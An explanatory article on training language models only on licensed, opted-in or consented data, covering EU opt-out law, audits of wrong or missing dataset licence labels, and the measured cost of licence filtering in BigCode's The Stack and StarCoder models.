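# Training AI on licensed and consented data: what it costs in capability and what it gains in accountability

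## Licences, opt-outs and consent, and how their cost is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that most developers gather from the public web without asking its authors. Some developers train only on text whose owners have licensed it, agreed to its use, or at least not objected. Their results help show how much ability a model loses when its developer leaves out usable text, and how much more outsiders can learn about its training data.

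Most of the text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The developer assembles a corpus, the body of text, code or images on which the model trains, and the model learns to predict the next token in it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and current corpora contain trillions of them. Developers then compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. For example, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of school and professional subjects, ARC has school science questions, and HellaSwag has short everyday scenes for which the model must pick the most likely ending.

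The web is the obvious place to find trillions of tokens, but copyright protects much of what is on it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that paying the people who wrote pretraining text would cost billions of dollars, even at low wage rates. It also notes that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers, the programs that copy pages in bulk, rose sharply in mid-2023, which suggests that many owners would refuse if asked.

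### The ladder of permission

It helps to order developers' rules by how much an owner must have done before a text goes into the corpus.

At the lowest level of consent, developers collect data without regard to its owners' wishes. The Pile, an early public corpus, drew on 22 sources without filtering by licence, and copyright holders later had it taken down under US law.

One step up, the developer obeys web opt-outs, using text unless its publisher has objected. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes large copies of the web, works this way. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl's crawler skips paywalled pages and sites that block it with a digital opt-out. FineWeb, a popular pretraining corpus, draws on Common Crawl and so inherits these exclusions. Its open licence covers only the compilation, and the pages' writers keep their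 copyright.

A stricter version applies opt-outs retroactively. The training data for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, also excludes text whose owners opted out only after it was crawled.

An opt-in rule reverses the default, so a text is excluded unless its owner has acted to allow its use. The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte corpus from 30 sources, admits only openly licensed and public-domain text. Kandpal and colleagues use the Open Definition, under which the owner must let anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. Among the licences written by the non-profit Creative Commons, CC BY and CC BY-SA both qualify. CC BY requires only credit, and CC BY-SA adds a share-alike condition, which requires adapted works to be released under the same terms.

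Permissively licensed corpora also exclude share-alike text. The GPT-NL Public Corpus, made for a Dutch language model, keeps public-domain text, text under CC BY or CC0 (a waiver of all rights), and code under the Apache 2.0, MIT, BSD or Unlicense licences.

At the top, the developer negotiates with each owner and usually pays. For example, GPT-NL has a second, proprietary dataset of content that owners licensed specifically to the project. The project does not publish that text.

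A text can meet a stricter standard of permission and still fail a looser one. If someone published a blog under CC BY and later blocked every AI crawler, the blog would satisfy the Common Pile's stricter rule but fail Apertus's.

### How a web opt-out works

The usual way to opt out is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website that lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should not fetch. Compliant crawlers read the file before copying anything, but it cannot stop a crawler that ignores it.

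The design of robots.txt dates from the early days of search engines and fits AI training badly. To block a particular crawler, a site owner has to know its name. The file applies to a site, so photographers can't use it to opt out pictures that appear on someone else's. It states who may fetch a page, but has no standard way to allow search indexing while refusing model training.

In the European Union the opt-out has legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive permits anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. This permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for online content. A provider of a general-purpose model then needs the rightholder's authorisation, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up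 to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

The EU's highest court is considering whether training a language model counts as text and data mining. The directive defines mining broadly, as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred the case to the EU court. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges, delivered his opinion. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the questions on training, since nothing indicated that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. For completeness,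 he added that the mining exception does, as a general rule, cover training. Szpunar (2026) cautions in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional. The judges may disagree with him and have yet to rule.

The meaning of "machine-readable" is still unsettled. In a photographer's case against the dataset maker LAION, a Hamburg appeal court held that a machine must be able to act on a copyright holder's opt-out. That requires a shared vocabulary, and none exists. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many internet standards, is drafting one. By December 2025 the draft defined two terms, neither close to consensus, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, a post by one of the draft's editors. By then the network company Cloudflare had launched its own signal with three categories, and a publishers'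 collective had released a rival protocol with more.

The Commission has tried to broker a list of agreed protocols. Stakeholders disagreed at the first workshop in June 2026 and the Commission postponed the second, according to Boniface de Champris's *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article for a blog that argues the technology industry's side. De Champris objects to opt-outs embedded in individual files because platforms routinely strip out such data. Creative Commons, which writes from an open-culture perspective, makes much the same complaint about the lack of a standard. Its submission to the Commission, *Key Issues* (2026), adds that crawlers ignore existing tools.

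A developer who wants to comply could still miss an opt-out, because the directive does not make robots.txt the only valid form and an owner could reserve rights in some other machine-readable way. Van Oort and colleagues found no crawling tool that could recognise every form with an acceptable error rate, so they took from Common Crawl only pages that carry a permissive licence.

### Why an open licence is weaker than consent

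An open licence seems a firmer basis for training because the owner has granted permission, but that permission is general and was often given years before anyone trained a language model. Kandpal and colleagues concede that using an open licence does not imply that the owner had training in mind, though they note that most open licences extend to media and formats not yet invented. That is a good argument about copyright but a weak one about consent, and they themselves call open licensing only a first step towards an ethical corpus.

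People often read a Creative Commons (CC) licence as permission for AI use, and Creative Commons accepts in its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) that this reading follows from the way the licences work. But creators who chose the same licence differ: some are content to see their work in AI systems, some object, and many fall somewhere in between. An owner who objects cannot add "no AI" to the licence, because a work with added restrictions may no longer be called CC-licensed. A stricter CC licence doesn't help much either. It may limit what people can do with the work while AI developers continue to use it under a copyright exception, as Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance* (September 2026) explains. The label may also be false if somebody has reposted the work under a licence its owner never gave, a practice called licence laundering.

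The restrictive Creative Commons terms are where developers part ways. Creative Commons has set out what each would require of a developer who took the most cautious reading:

| Term | What a cautious developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Attribution (BY) | Credit the source, for which a link to the dataset could be enough |
| Share-alike (SA) | Release a publicly shared model or output based on the work under the same licence |
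| Non-commercial (NC) | Keep every stage free of commercial gain, from copying the data to sharing the model |
| No derivatives (ND) | Leave the work out of the training data |

Creative Commons adds that this probably goes further than the law requires. Licence terms apply only to uses that need copyright permission. Even then, the attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives terms apply only when somebody publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, whereas the non-commercial term applies to every use that needs permission.

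Which licences are acceptable depends largely on whether a trained model is an adaptation of its training text, and no court has settled that. Van Oort and colleagues assume that it could be, partly because models sometimes memorise passages. They therefore exclude no-derivatives texts, which forbid adaptation, and share-alike texts, since a company that used them might have to release its model under a share-alike licence. They also exclude non-commercial texts because they want a model that businesses can use. Kandpal and colleagues also exclude non-commercial and no-derivatives works, but they keep share-alike works.

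Rejecting share-alike licences rules out a good deal of text, including Wikipedia and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. GPT-NL does not use Wikipedia, and KL3M, another corpus whose makers reject share-alike, consists almost entirely of government documents. The share-alike clause exists to protect the commons, and Szkalej and Senftleben of the University of Amsterdam observe in their study of share-alike and machine learning that many open projects rely on it to keep others from appropriating shared work. Leaving such text out respects the condition, but a developer who trains on it and then closes the model may defeat the clause's purpose while staying within the law.

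Where the EU's mining exception applies, it overrides the licence, so a developer may mine a work for profit even if its licence is non-commercial, provided the owner has not opted out. If the owner makes a separate opt-out, the exception no longer applies and the licence terms do, according to the Nexa Center, an internet research centre in Turin. The work would then be open to non-commercial mining only. Limiting a corpus to permissively licensed text is therefore stricter than EU law requires.

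### What a fair measurement would hold fixed

All these rules shrink the corpus, and the natural measure of the damage is the capability cost:

capability cost = score(unrestricted data) − score(restricted data)

The models being compared must have the same size and design, use the same amount of computing power for training, and be evaluated in the same way. If a model scores 60 per cent after training on unrestricted text and an otherwise identical one scores 57 after training on restricted text, the restriction lowers performance by three percentage points on that benchmark. On another benchmark, the restricted model may score higher. Fan and colleagues (2025) use the term "data compliance gap" for the difference in performance that results from obeying web opt-outs.

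Few published comparisons meet these conditions. Most set a finished model trained on restricted data beside a finished model trained on something else, and the two differ in several ways at once. Write S(D, N, R) for the score of a model trained on data D, for N tokens, with training recipe R. Let U stand for unrestricted and L for licensed or otherwise limited. The raw difference then splits exactly into parts:

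```
S(U, N_U, R_U) − S(L, N_L, R_L)
  =  S(U, N_U, R_U) − S(U, N_L, R_U)     fewer tokens
  +  S(U, N_L, R_U) − S(U, N_L, R_L)     a different recipe
  +  S(U, N_L, R_L) − S(L, N_L, R_L)     capability cost
```

Only the last line answers the question, and calculating it requires a model that hardly anyone trains, one that uses unrestricted data with the restricted model's budget and recipe. The sizes of the parts can also depend on the order of the steps.

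Token count is the easiest of these to spot. Kandpal and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter Comma models on 1 and 2 trillion tokens. For reference, they include Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion. Qwen3 8B scores higher on most tests, but it was trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens, so the result is very weak evidence about the effect of licences.

Restricting training data does make it scarcer, but a small test can miss this effect. In a controlled comparison, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. Every corpus holds far more text than that, so the comparison shows how the kind of text affects a model but reveals little about how soon the text runs out. For the 2-trillion-token Comma run, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and they doubt that the result is the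 best their corpus could give. The measured loss in capability therefore depends on the training budget and will probably grow with it.

The effect of the mix of subjects and styles is harder to separate, because it is part of the capability loss. Openly licensed text leans towards science, government and law, where institutions publish under clear terms, and includes little of the chat and hobby writing common on the web. In the 28-billion-token test, the Common Pile model beat the FineWeb model on MMLU and ARC but did clearly worse on HellaSwag, a benchmark where personal blogs, tutorials and sports pages matter most. A better search for openly licensed hobby writing might narrow that gap. The gap is due partly to the licence rule and partly to what this team happened to collect, and averaging over benchmarks would hide both effects.

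*Dynaword* (Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of a corpus's size from that of its content. It reports training a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on three datasets in turn: an older Danish corpus, a sample of the paper's own openly licensed corpus cut to the same size, and the full licensed corpus. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of tokens that remain plausible to the model at each step, so lower is better. Compared with the older corpus, the size-matched sample improved perplexity by 18 per cent on average and the full corpus by 26 per cent. The gains varied widely by type of text. On fiction, the matched sample brought a gain of 33 per cent and the full corpus 38 per cent. On recent Wikipedia articles the figures were 3.7 and 13 per cent, so most of the gain there came from the extra text. Neither corpus was an unrestricted web crawl, so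 the experiment doesn't measure how much capability is lost by using only licensed data, but others could copy its design.

Results also depend on the recipe, meaning everything else the developer chooses, including filters, the weight given to each source, the learning rate and the order of the material. Restricted corpora often come from small teams with few trial runs, which would make the restriction look more harmful to capability than it is. Comparisons with older models can have the opposite bias. The Comma models date from 2025, and Kandpal and colleagues compare them with models of the same size and token count from 2023 and 2024, among them Meta's first two Llama generations. Matching compute in this way removes the token problem, but it doesn't show how a 2025 recipe would have done on unrestricted text. If recipes improved in the meantime, the comparison makes the open data look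 better than it is. Test questions can also leak into a corpus. Kandpal and colleagues dropped one standard benchmark, Winogrande, because their own training data included it.

### Costs that no benchmark shows

Training on licensed and consented data takes staff time and money. To find openly licensed web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. Because a marker may refer to a single image on an otherwise protected page, they also checked the thousand largest domains by hand. For speech, they manually selected more than 2,000 YouTube channels. Enevoldsen and colleagues refer difficult licences to their university's legal advisers. The GPT-NL team took a Utrecht archive's scans of works old enough to be out of copyright and converted them into machine-readable text themselves. Capability scores don't reflect this labour or licence fees,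 though fees can determine whether a small developer attempts the strictest standard of permission.

Unrestricted data also has costs of this kind, though they tend to come later. Enevoldsen and colleagues report that a leading Danish language model became unavailable to the public after threats of legal action, and that the makers of the Nordic Pile, a large Scandinavian corpus, never released it, presumably because of copyright.

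## How often licence labels are wrong

Developers who train only on openly licensed data go by licence metadata, the label that states a dataset's or document's licence, and rarely ask each owner for permission. When a label is more permissive than the actual licence, they include data whose owners restricted it. They also leave out data that owners were happy to share if its label is missing.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the first extensive check of licence labels, covering 1,858 text datasets. A volunteer group of the same name, made up of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, did the work. The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2024), appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence.

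All the datasets are for fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses example questions and answers to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. Researchers made them specifically for machine learning, and they are far smaller than pretraining corpora, so their error rates don't apply directly to web pages.

### How the team found the creators' licence

Several groups often handle a dataset before a developer downloads it. To make SQuAD, a set of reading questions, researchers took excerpts from more than 500 Wikipedia articles and paid crowd workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. Other teams bundle datasets like this into collections of several hundred and upload the result. Any of these groups can attach a licence, and the developer may see only the last one.

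Mahari and colleagues picked 44 popular collections and gathered every licence reported for each dataset in them, including those listed on GitHub (a site for sharing code), Hugging Face (datasets and models) and Papers with Code (which linked papers to code and datasets). They then searched for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They counted a GitHub licence only if the repository tied it to the data, and a Hugging Face label only if the creators had uploaded it themselves. If they found nothing, they recorded the licence as unspecified.

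The team sorted the results into four categories: commercial use allowed, non-commercial only, academic only, and unspecified. They then compared each dataset's category with the one implied by its label on each site. This method leaves some errors uncounted. The categories are broad, so a CC BY dataset that a site listed as MIT would pass, because both licences allow commercial use. The team also took the creators' own licence as correct without establishing whether the creators had the right to license everything in the dataset.

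### What the percentages are shares of

The paper's abstract reports licence omission above 70 per cent and error rates above 50 per cent. In the detailed counts behind these figures, "restricted" means non-commercial or academic only, and every percentage is a share of all 1,858 datasets.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence listed | 1,339 (72%) | 1,289 (69%) | 1,299 (70%) |
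| Same category as the team found | 807 (43%) | 655 (35%) | 1,001 (54%) |
| Listed for commercial use, creators restricted it | 58 (3%) | 122 (7%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Listed as restricted, creators allowed commercial use | 0 | 3 (0.2%) | 23 (1%) |
| Licence listed, team found none from the creators | 112 (6%) | 175 (9%) | 47 (3%) |

About 70 per cent of datasets on every site had no licence listed. The team found a licence elsewhere for roughly two thirds of the datasets that GitHub and Hugging Face listed without one, so most of those gaps were avoidable.

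An error rate above 50 per cent holds for Hugging Face whether or not missing labels count as errors, for GitHub only if they do, and for Papers with Code in neither case. Across all the datasets, the site's category differed from the team's in 57 per cent of cases on GitHub, 65 per cent on Hugging Face and 46 per cent on Papers with Code, but most of these mismatches are missing labels. Among datasets that had a label, the mismatch was 33 per cent on GitHub, 54 per cent on Hugging Face and 14 per cent on Papers with Code.

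Mahari and colleagues report that labels were too permissive for 29 per cent of datasets on GitHub, 27 per cent on Hugging Face and 16 per cent on Papers with Code. These figures include restricted datasets with no label. Outright contradictions were rarer. On Hugging Face, 122 restricted datasets were listed for commercial use, with only three errors in the other direction. Papers with Code had few contradictions, and in most of them the label was stricter than the licence.

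Of the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed for commercial use, the audit confirmed the label for 176. The creators had restricted another 122, and the team found no licence from the creators for the remaining 164. Hugging Face also listed no licence for 677 datasets whose creators did allow commercial use. Papers with Code was much more reliable, with 313 of its 351 commercial labels confirmed.

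These numbers are less reliable because five collections supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets and the team kept duplicates, so one uploader's mistake could count many times. The team also treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms made up 12.3 per cent of the licences the team recorded, and it is disputed whether they bind people who did not generate the output themselves.

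### The ways a label fails

A missing label is the most common failure and the most ambiguous, because the creator may not have chosen a licence or an uploader may not have copied it. Mahari and colleagues could not find a licence for 570 datasets.

Researchers often publish data and code in one GitHub repository with a single licence meant for the code. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistake it for the data's licence and copy it into the dataset's label. That would help explain why the errors on GitHub and Hugging Face lean towards permissive labels, since software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow commercial use.

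Licence laundering is more serious, because copying labels carefully would not fix it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik, circulated under an MIT label although the rights holders had granted no permission. A developer who traced the label back to the dataset's maker would still have found an MIT licence. A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

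A compiler's licence can also be genuine but cover only the compiler's own contribution, as with FineWeb. SQuAD's creators could license their questions, but the Wikipedia text came with its own terms. According to Mahari and colleagues, most developers appear to assume that they alone own their datasets.

Audits that compare one label per dataset also miss cases where a Creative Commons mark covers only one image on a page. The Common Pile checked domains by hand because of this problem.

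Finally, licence terms can disappear when people combine datasets. Mahari and colleagues found that people who repackage collections frequently overwrite share-alike licences with stricter or looser conditions.

### A dataset with three sources

In an invented example, a compiler combines 10,000 encyclopaedia passages under CC BY-SA, 10,000 exam questions that a university released under CC BY-NC, and 10,000 puzzles of their own under CC BY. They then upload all 30,000 items under CC BY, which is the wrong licence for the passages and exam questions.

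| Source | Licence | Commercial use | Credit | Share-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | CC BY-SA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exam questions | CC BY-NC | No | Yes | No |
| Puzzles | CC BY | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whole dataset, strictest term in each column | | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler's label | CC BY | Yes | Yes | No |

The audit team used the strictest-term rule when a dataset had several licences. This rule works well as a warning, since anyone who uses the whole dataset should assume they must credit every source, avoid commercial use and share adaptations of the passages under the same terms.

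But the compiler could not license the whole collection under the strictest terms. If the items stay separate, each keeps its own licence, and the right label is a list of those licences. If the compiler merges a passage and an exam question into one new item, no licence can cover it, because CC BY-SA requires terms that allow commercial use and the university forbade commercial use.

The list is also more useful to a developer. The Common Pile accepts share-alike text, so 20,000 items would qualify under its rule, while only the 10,000 puzzles would qualify under GPT-NL's, which excludes such text. Both projects would have to reject everything if they knew only the strictest terms, and would accept everything, including the exam questions, if they knew only the compiler's label.

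### Tracing the sources behind a dataset

Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, extended the manual audit to 3,916 datasets and also read the terms of the websites and models the data came from. Datasets with non-commercial licences held 21 per cent of the text, 26 per cent of the speech and 33 per cent of the video. When the team counted restrictions on any of a dataset's sources, the shares rose to 99.8, 78 and 99 per cent.

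A dataset counts as restricted if any one of its sources is, so these figures don't mean that nearly all the text is off limits. When a text dataset is restricted, the reason is often that a commercial model wrote some of it.

Manual tracing is slow, so LG AI Research, the Korean company's AI laboratory, automated it. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, describe an AI agent that finds a dataset's licence on the web, lists what its makers built it from, and repeats the search for every item on the list until it finds no further sources. It scores each dataset, model or service on 18 criteria, such as whether the licence allows commercial use and modification. A dataset's overall score on a criterion is the lowest found anywhere in its ancestry:

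```
overall score of d on criterion k
  = lowest score on k among d and everything d was built from,
    directly or indirectly
```

Kim and colleagues ran the agent on 3,612 datasets, of which 3,000 were the most downloaded on Hugging Face and 612 came from the Data Provenance Initiative's collection. The agent's search led to 17,429 datasets, models and other items, and the longest chain was 16 levels deep. Of the 2,852 datasets whose own licence seemed to allow commercial use, 605, or 21 per cent, still qualified for it after the agent checked their ancestors.

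The other 79 per cent are not necessarily forbidden. The agent found licence terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 items, and under the scoring rules an unclear licence rules out the commercial class, so one undocumented ancestor can disqualify a dataset. An ancestor that the agent lists by mistake can also disqualify one, while a real ancestor that it misses will make a dataset look safer than it is.

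To test the agent, the team drew 216 datasets from the thousand most downloaded on Hugging Face and had five legal experts agree on the right answers. They measured accuracy as the number of items on both the agent's list and the experts' list, divided by the number on at least one of them. The agent scored 81 per cent on finding sources and 96 per cent on finding licence terms, against 64 and 88 per cent for lawyers working alone. It took 53 seconds and cost 29 cents per dataset, compared with 40 minutes and $207 for a lawyer.

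This makes tracing at scale affordable, but an agent that is 81 per cent accurate at one step will be less accurate over several, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread through the chain. According to LG AI Research's *About NEXUS* page, attorneys also check all the findings in the public database, though the company does not guarantee their accuracy.

### From dataset to model to application

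Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), a group at Queen's University in Canada, traced licences downstream, from datasets on Hugging Face to the models trained on them and then to applications on GitHub. For *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, they collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models and linked popular models to about 136,000 repositories. They then checked whether each licence was compatible with the next one in the chain, using a rulebook they had extended to cover licences written for AI models.

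The percentage of links in conflict depends heavily on the rulebook. The table gives it under the paper's own rulebook, the one behind the European Commission's licensing tool, and one from an earlier academic study.

| Link | Queen's rulebook | EU rulebook | Earlier study's rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5 | 12.1 | 1.4 |
| Model to application | 35.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Dataset to application | 25.0 | 8.6 | 0.7 |

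Most of the gap between 35.5 and 3.2 per cent comes from how AI-specific licences are treated. These licences often require applications to pass on their terms, such as bans on certain uses, but the EU rulebook does not cover these licences. Applications that replaced such a licence with a permissive one made up 84.9 per cent of the model-to-application conflicts. The dataset-to-model figure changes less under the EU rulebook, which gives 12.1 per cent. The most common conflict between datasets and models was a permissively licensed model trained on a share-alike dataset.

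Even an accurate label may not be enough to rely on. MIT, Apache 2.0 and similar licences require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked for both in 1,015 datasets with such labels. The full text was missing from 96.5 per cent, and only 2.3 per cent had both, compared with 74.2 per cent of 16,408 applications on GitHub. This is often a clerical failure that the owner could quickly fix, so it is a different kind of problem from Books3, but users who don't receive the copyright notice can't pass it on as the licence requires.

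The group's July 2026 audit, *Don't Trust the Label*, is the broadest. It covers 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3 per cent of them include at least one item with no declared licence. A popular dataset is counted once for every chain it appears in. ImageNet-1K, a standard image collection with no declared licence, reaches 1,709 applications. Jewitt and colleagues found that a tenth of the unlabelled datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had been trained on unlabelled data. Fixing a small number of records could therefore help a great deal, though it would not help with The Pile, one of these datasets, because the problem there is the contents.

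Among the chains with a licence at every stage, share-alike terms survived from dataset to application in 4.7 per cent of cases and permissive terms in 95.1 per cent. Most applications have a permissive licence anyway, so a permissive label will seem to survive whether or not anyone passed it on, which makes the contrast less informative. The audit also counts any change of licence category as laundering, including a change between a dataset and a model. This is broader than the usual meaning of the term, since nobody has settled whether a model must carry its data's licence.

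Another 2026 study, *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, maps declared licences in software built on language models, across 12,180 repositories, 3,988 models and 708 datasets. All such studies are limited to what developers disclose. In August 2025, developers had declared the training datasets for 7.1 per cent of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face.

### Whether labels have improved

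Dataset creators seem to have become more likely to choose a licence. In the original audit, between about 50 and 80 per cent of datasets from before 2022 had no licence, compared with 12 per cent of those from 2023. The newer licences were also stricter. They restricted 61 per cent of the 2023 datasets to non-commercial or academic use, compared with an average of 20 per cent in earlier years.

There is little sign that the labels on hosting sites have improved. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which 74.7 per cent of all Hugging Face datasets had no recognisable licence tag. The figure in the 2023 audit was 69 per cent, but that audit left out obscure uploads that the 2025 count includes. None of the later audits repeated the 2023 comparison on the same datasets, so any trend in error rates is unknown.

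Many of the errors look fixable. The 2025 Queen's audit included a prototype tool that could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts between models and applications. For 14.2 per cent of the conflicts between datasets and models, no change of label would help, as with the merged exam questions above.

### When a wrong label matters

A wrong label does not necessarily make the use unlawful, because some uses need no permission. The EU's text and data mining exception covers some of them, and in the United States training may qualify as fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's consent. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about pirated books, a federal court held that training on them was fair use. The audits also disagree about datasets with no licence. Mahari and colleagues argue that developers can often treat them as commercially usable, while Jewitt and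 colleagues hold that the creator legally keeps all rights by default.

The objection is right about what these percentages measure. They count mismatched or missing records, and nobody should quote them as rates of infringement.

Even if training on a work is fair use, a developer still has reason to check the records of where its copy came from. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the court held that acquiring and keeping pirated copies of books was not fair use. Anthropic settled the dispute over where the books came from for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Mahari and colleagues argue that fair use probably gives less protection when a dataset was made specifically for training models, because the developer is using it for its original purpose.

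A copyright exception for training also doesn't necessarily let a developer republish the data. This matters for accountability because outsiders can inspect a corpus fully only if the developer is allowed to share it, which requires licences that the owners actually granted. An uploader who relabels non-commercial data as MIT misstates what the owner consented to, even if a court would allow the training, and every developer who filters by that label repeats the error.

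## The Stack: licence-filtered code and requests for removal

Open-source programmers have attached licences to their work for decades, so code looks like an easy place to start training on permitted data. BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, tried this in 2022 with The Stack, a corpus of code from public GitHub repositories, the folders in which programmers keep their projects. A second version followed in 2024, and BigCode trained its StarCoder and StarCoder2 models on the two versions. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), The Stack has been the most influential resource for pretraining code models. BigCode's scores date from 2022 to 2024, and coding models have improved so much since then that the scores are now useful mainly for comparing datasets.

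### Detecting the licence

For *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) took 221 million repository names from a public log of GitHub activity and managed to copy 137 million of the repositories. Only about a tenth of the 51.8 billion files in them were unique, and the team stored those, which totalled 92 terabytes.

For 26.4 million repositories, the log included a licence that the owner had selected on GitHub. The team ran a licence detector on the rest. More than 80 per cent of all the repositories had no licence that the detector could find.

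A repository counted as permissively licensed only if every licence found in it was permissive, but a file qualified if it appeared in at least one such repository. If someone had copied a restricted file into an MIT-licensed project, the file could therefore enter The Stack as MIT code. Kocetkov and colleagues acknowledge this risk and ask users to report misclassified files.

BigCode left out copyleft licences such as the GPL, the software equivalent of share-alike, because copyleft advocates had objected strongly that models and their output might breach the terms. But its first list of 18 licences mistakenly included three weak copyleft ones (MPL, LGPL and EPL), which the team learned only after running its experiments. Version 1.1 dropped the affected files, which made up less than 0.5 per cent of the Python code. For that release, BigCode relied on the Blue Oak Council, which rates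 open-source licences, and its new list had 193 permissive licences.

For version 2, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, took the code from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, and assigned licences to individual files. GitHub's log gave no licence for 97 per cent of the repositories. In those, the team ran a licence detector on files likely to mention a licence, such as LICENSE or README, and applied each licence it found to all files in the same folder and its subfolders. A GPL notice in one folder would affect only that folder and its subfolders, whereas in version 1 it could exclude the whole repository.

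### Files with no licence

Version 1 left out repositories with no detectable licence, but version 2 included unlicensed files alongside permissively licensed ones. Version 2 still excluded copyleft code, because there was relatively little of it and the team was unsure how the copyleft community felt about training.

This is an odd result if the aim is consent, because copyleft authors have given permission on conditions and authors of unlicensed files have given none. A missing licence may only mean that the author never thought about it, but that is no basis for assuming agreement. Version 2 is therefore not a permissively licensed corpus, and it includes unlicensed files on an opt-out basis.

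### Duplicates and personal data

Programmers constantly copy one another's code, often with small changes. In version 1 the team treated two files as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity, the size of their overlap divided by the size of the two combined, exceeded 0.85. Version 2 lowered the threshold to 0.7 and favoured the copy from the repository with the most stars and forks, GitHub's measures of popularity. The copy that was kept may therefore come from a repository that doesn't belong to the code's original author.

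Kocetkov and colleagues give the volume left after each step for 30 popular languages in the first release:

| Step | Size | Files |
|---|---|---|
| All code, any licence or none | 29.6 TB | 1,633 million |
| Permissively licensed | 3.1 TB | 317 million |
| Near-duplicates removed | 1.5 TB | 195 million |

The licence rule removed about nine tenths of the code, but the share varied widely by language. About half of the Rust code remained, compared with roughly 1 per cent of the SQL.

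BigCode's *The Stack v2* reports that version 2 is about ten times larger, at 67.5 terabytes before near-deduplication and 32.1 after it. Much of the growth probably comes from unlicensed files. Quality filters and caps on the most common languages then reduced the data for 32 popular languages from 6.5 terabytes to the 1.9 used for the largest StarCoder2 model.

The first release still contained names, email addresses and passwords that programmers had left in their code. To find them, BigCode paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark such details in 12,000 samples, then trained a detector called StarPII on the marked samples. It scored 90 per cent on F1, a measure that balances missed items against false alarms. BigCode used it to mask personal details in the training data for both StarCoder generations. Masking replaces text inside files, so it barely changes the volume of data.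 A malware scan for version 2 removed 59,442 files out of 654 million.

### What the licence rule cost

Kocetkov and colleagues trained identical 350-million-parameter models on different versions of the Python data. Each model processed 236 billion tokens, so the performance gap between the all-licence and permissive models is the capability lost by filtering the data by licence.

The main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. For each problem, the model reads a description and writes a function that must pass automatic tests. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems a model solves with one attempt, and pass@100 is the percentage it solves at least once in 100 attempts.

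| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| All licences, near-duplicates kept | 13.1 | 36.7 |
| Permissive only, near-duplicates kept | 11.0 | 27.2 |
| All licences, near-duplicates removed | 16.6 | 44.0 |
| Permissive only, near-duplicates removed | 13.9 | 37.0 |

With near-duplicates removed, training only on permissively licensed code lowered pass@1 by 2.7 points and pass@100 by 7.0. Removing near-duplicates raised the permissive model's pass@100 by 9.8 points, so the permissive model trained without near-duplicates did about as well as a model trained on all the code with near-duplicates left in.

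The paper's abstract emphasises that permissively licensed code is enough to match earlier results. The permissive model did match two earlier models of similar size, OpenAI's Codex (36.3 on pass@100) and Salesforce's CodeGen (35.2). But those two were trained with different recipes, and the all-licence model, trained with the same recipe as the permissive one, scored higher than all three.

Some training files contained HumanEval problems. When the team removed them and trained again, the pass@100 gap grew to 9.5 points. On MBPP, a second benchmark with 500 test problems, the gap was 6.3 points. A 2.7-point gap on HumanEval is only about four problems, but the all-licence model scored higher in every comparison, so licence filtering probably does lower performance.

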